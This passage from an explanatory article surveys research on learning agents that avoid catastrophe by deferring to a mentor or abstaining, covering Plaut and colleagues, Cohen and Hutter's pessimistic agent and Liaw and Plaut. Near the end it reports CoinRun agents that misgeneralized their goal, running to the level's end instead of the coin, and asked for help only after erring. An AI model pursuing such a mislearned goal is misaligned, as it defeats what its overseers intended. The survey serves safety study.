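For the third step, they divide the regret into two parts: regret from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent reaches, and regret from reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached. The second part can be very large, because one wrong door early on can lose the agent a reward of 1 in every later round. They prove that the two parts together are at most T + 1 times the agent's regret in the catastrophe problem. For this bound to make even the average regret in reward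 vanish, the total regret in the catastrophe problem has to vanish.

Suppose a single number describes each situation and the agent has 100 million rounds. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the recommended settings have the agent ask the mentor in a random 1% of rounds, so it makes about 100 mistakes for each one that the mentor's answers reveal. It acts alone only if a similar situation lies within a distance of 0.0001, so each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.0001L. The total added risk is about 0.01L, and the average loss of reward is about 0.01L per round.

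Most situations take more than one number to describe. The share of rounds in which the agent asks a question falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where n is the number of dimensions, meaning how many numbers describe a situation. The table again leaves out logarithms and constants.

| Dimensions (n) | Share of rounds with a question when T is a million | Rounds needed to bring the share down to 1% |
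|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. A large part of the problem is that the agent starts with no knowledge and has to ask questions across the whole space of situations. They suggest giving the agent recorded examples first, which could reduce the number of questions considerably.

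Their result covers infinitely many states, unlike Kosoy's, but guarantees only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor. Kosoy's agent does nearly as well as the best possible plan, even if its advisor rarely follows that plan.

### A pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that guards against disasters nobody has foreseen. The agent assigns a probability to each of a set of world-models. It selects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the plan whose worst case across those models is best.

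Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Under them, the ramp is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0, and the corridor is worth 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. With β = 0.8, the agent considers only the first two models and takes the ramp, whose worst case is 0.8. With β = 0.95, it considers all three and takes the corridor, because the ramp's worst case falls to 0.

An agent that plans for the worst case would hardly explore, so it sometimes lets a mentor act. To decide when, it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates the reward the mentor would get under them. It defers to the mentor if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring approaches zero.

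Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any event E, the agent's set includes a model that matches the real world exactly until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. (E can be anything that a computer could detect within the limits set for the world-models.) As long as E has not happened, no evidence can count against this model relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps taking the model seriously, and any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent picks another plan or defers to the mentor. The chance that it ever causes E for the first time is at most

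(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the initial probability of the doomed model divided by w. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even know what it is. But if w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping this chance below 1% takes a β of 0.9999999, and a designer would not know w or c.

The agent also avoids new things that are harmless. A sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably never be the first to knock somebody down, but it will probably never be the first to use a new and safer lift either. It can still improve on the mentor with familiar actions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin. One action earns twice as much as the other, and the agent learns to choose it more than half the time.

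The results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor. The comparison also starts from the agent's present situation, so an agent already in a trap could match the mentor by doing as well as the mentor would from inside it. Only the safety theorem gives a reason to expect the agent to avoid traps. Both this agent and Kosoy's must have the true world among their models. Kosoy's finite list might leave out a scarf caught in a wheel. Cohen and Hutter allow sets of models so large that an omission is unlikely, but the calculation is then intractable.

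### Mentors who make mistakes

An agent can have low regret relative to its mentor and still be unsafe if the mentor is unsafe. A mentor with a 0.9999 chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round will probably cause one within 10,000 rounds, and an agent with zero regret does no better. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no nearly safe mentor exists.

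A mentor's rare mistake can also mislead the agent about what is permitted. Kosoy's agent treats an action as safe if the advisor might take it. If the advisor enters a trap once in 1,000 visits, the agent may take the same action without asking, even though it has not yet learned where the action leads. For the pessimistic agent, a disaster the mentor has caused once is no longer unprecedented, so the theorem does not rule out a second one.

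All these agents learn from the mentor's actions rather than from approvals. Approval is less reliable, even from an attentive supervisor. Cohen and Hutter note that people may fail to recognise a dangerous series of actions that is too complicated for them to stumble into themselves.

### Unanswered questions

The theorems count questions but assume that the mentor answers each one immediately, although people's attention is often scarce. In the example with 100 million rounds, the agent asks about 10,000 questions because a situation is unfamiliar. If 1% of these go unanswered and the agent guesses, it makes 100 guesses with no limit on the possible damage. If half are wrong and each wrong guess has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39%.

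In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) remove the mentor and let the agent abstain instead. Abstaining always earns zero, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Similar situations give similar rewards. The agent knows one kind of situation in which acting is worthwhile. It acts only within a certain distance of that kind of situation, and abstains where experience has shown that acting does harm. If the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the agent's average regret approaches zero.

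This fails if every situation is far from the familiar one. Suppose acting either earns 1 in each of 1,000 rounds or loses 999 each time, and the agent doesn't know which. An agent that never acts misses out on 1,000 in the first case, and an agent that tries even once loses at least 999 in the second. Abstaining also has to be safe, which it isn't for a robot halfway up a ramp.

### Mentors who are hard to predict

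The impossibility theorem applies if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. A simple mentor can also be a problem, because the 2025 theorem requires some policy in the known class to match the mentor's choices exactly. If two porters share the job and prefer different routes, there may be no such policy, even if both routes are safe. The usual learning guarantees are then weaker, and Plaut and colleagues say they are too weak for the last reduction to work.

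A larger class of policies is more likely to include the mentor's policy, but it makes the computation harder. If the class has a VC dimension of 5, each situation is described by one number, and there are a million rounds, the 2024 algorithm may have to keep weights for up to about 10²⁸ candidate policies.

### Situations that only look alike

Without local generalization, the problem cannot be solved even for some simple classes of policy. If any departure from the mentor's action means certain catastrophe, the agent must avoid every mistake, and no agent that asks the mentor only occasionally can do that.

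Plaut and colleagues defend the assumption with the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk does jump at 3 mm, they argue, size alone is a poor measure of similarity, and a better measure would put the two spots far apart. This is reasonable, but somebody still has to find that measure. The agent needs only the distance to the nearest relevant earlier case, but that distance must be exactly right. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built yet.

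In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) show how such detection can fail. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game. The coin was at the end of the level during training, so an agent could learn to run there instead of to the coin. Asking a supervisor for help consistently improved the agents' performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, so moving the coin could not make the situation look unfamiliar. A late request for help is still useful in CoinRun, but at the two doors it would come after the robot had gone through.
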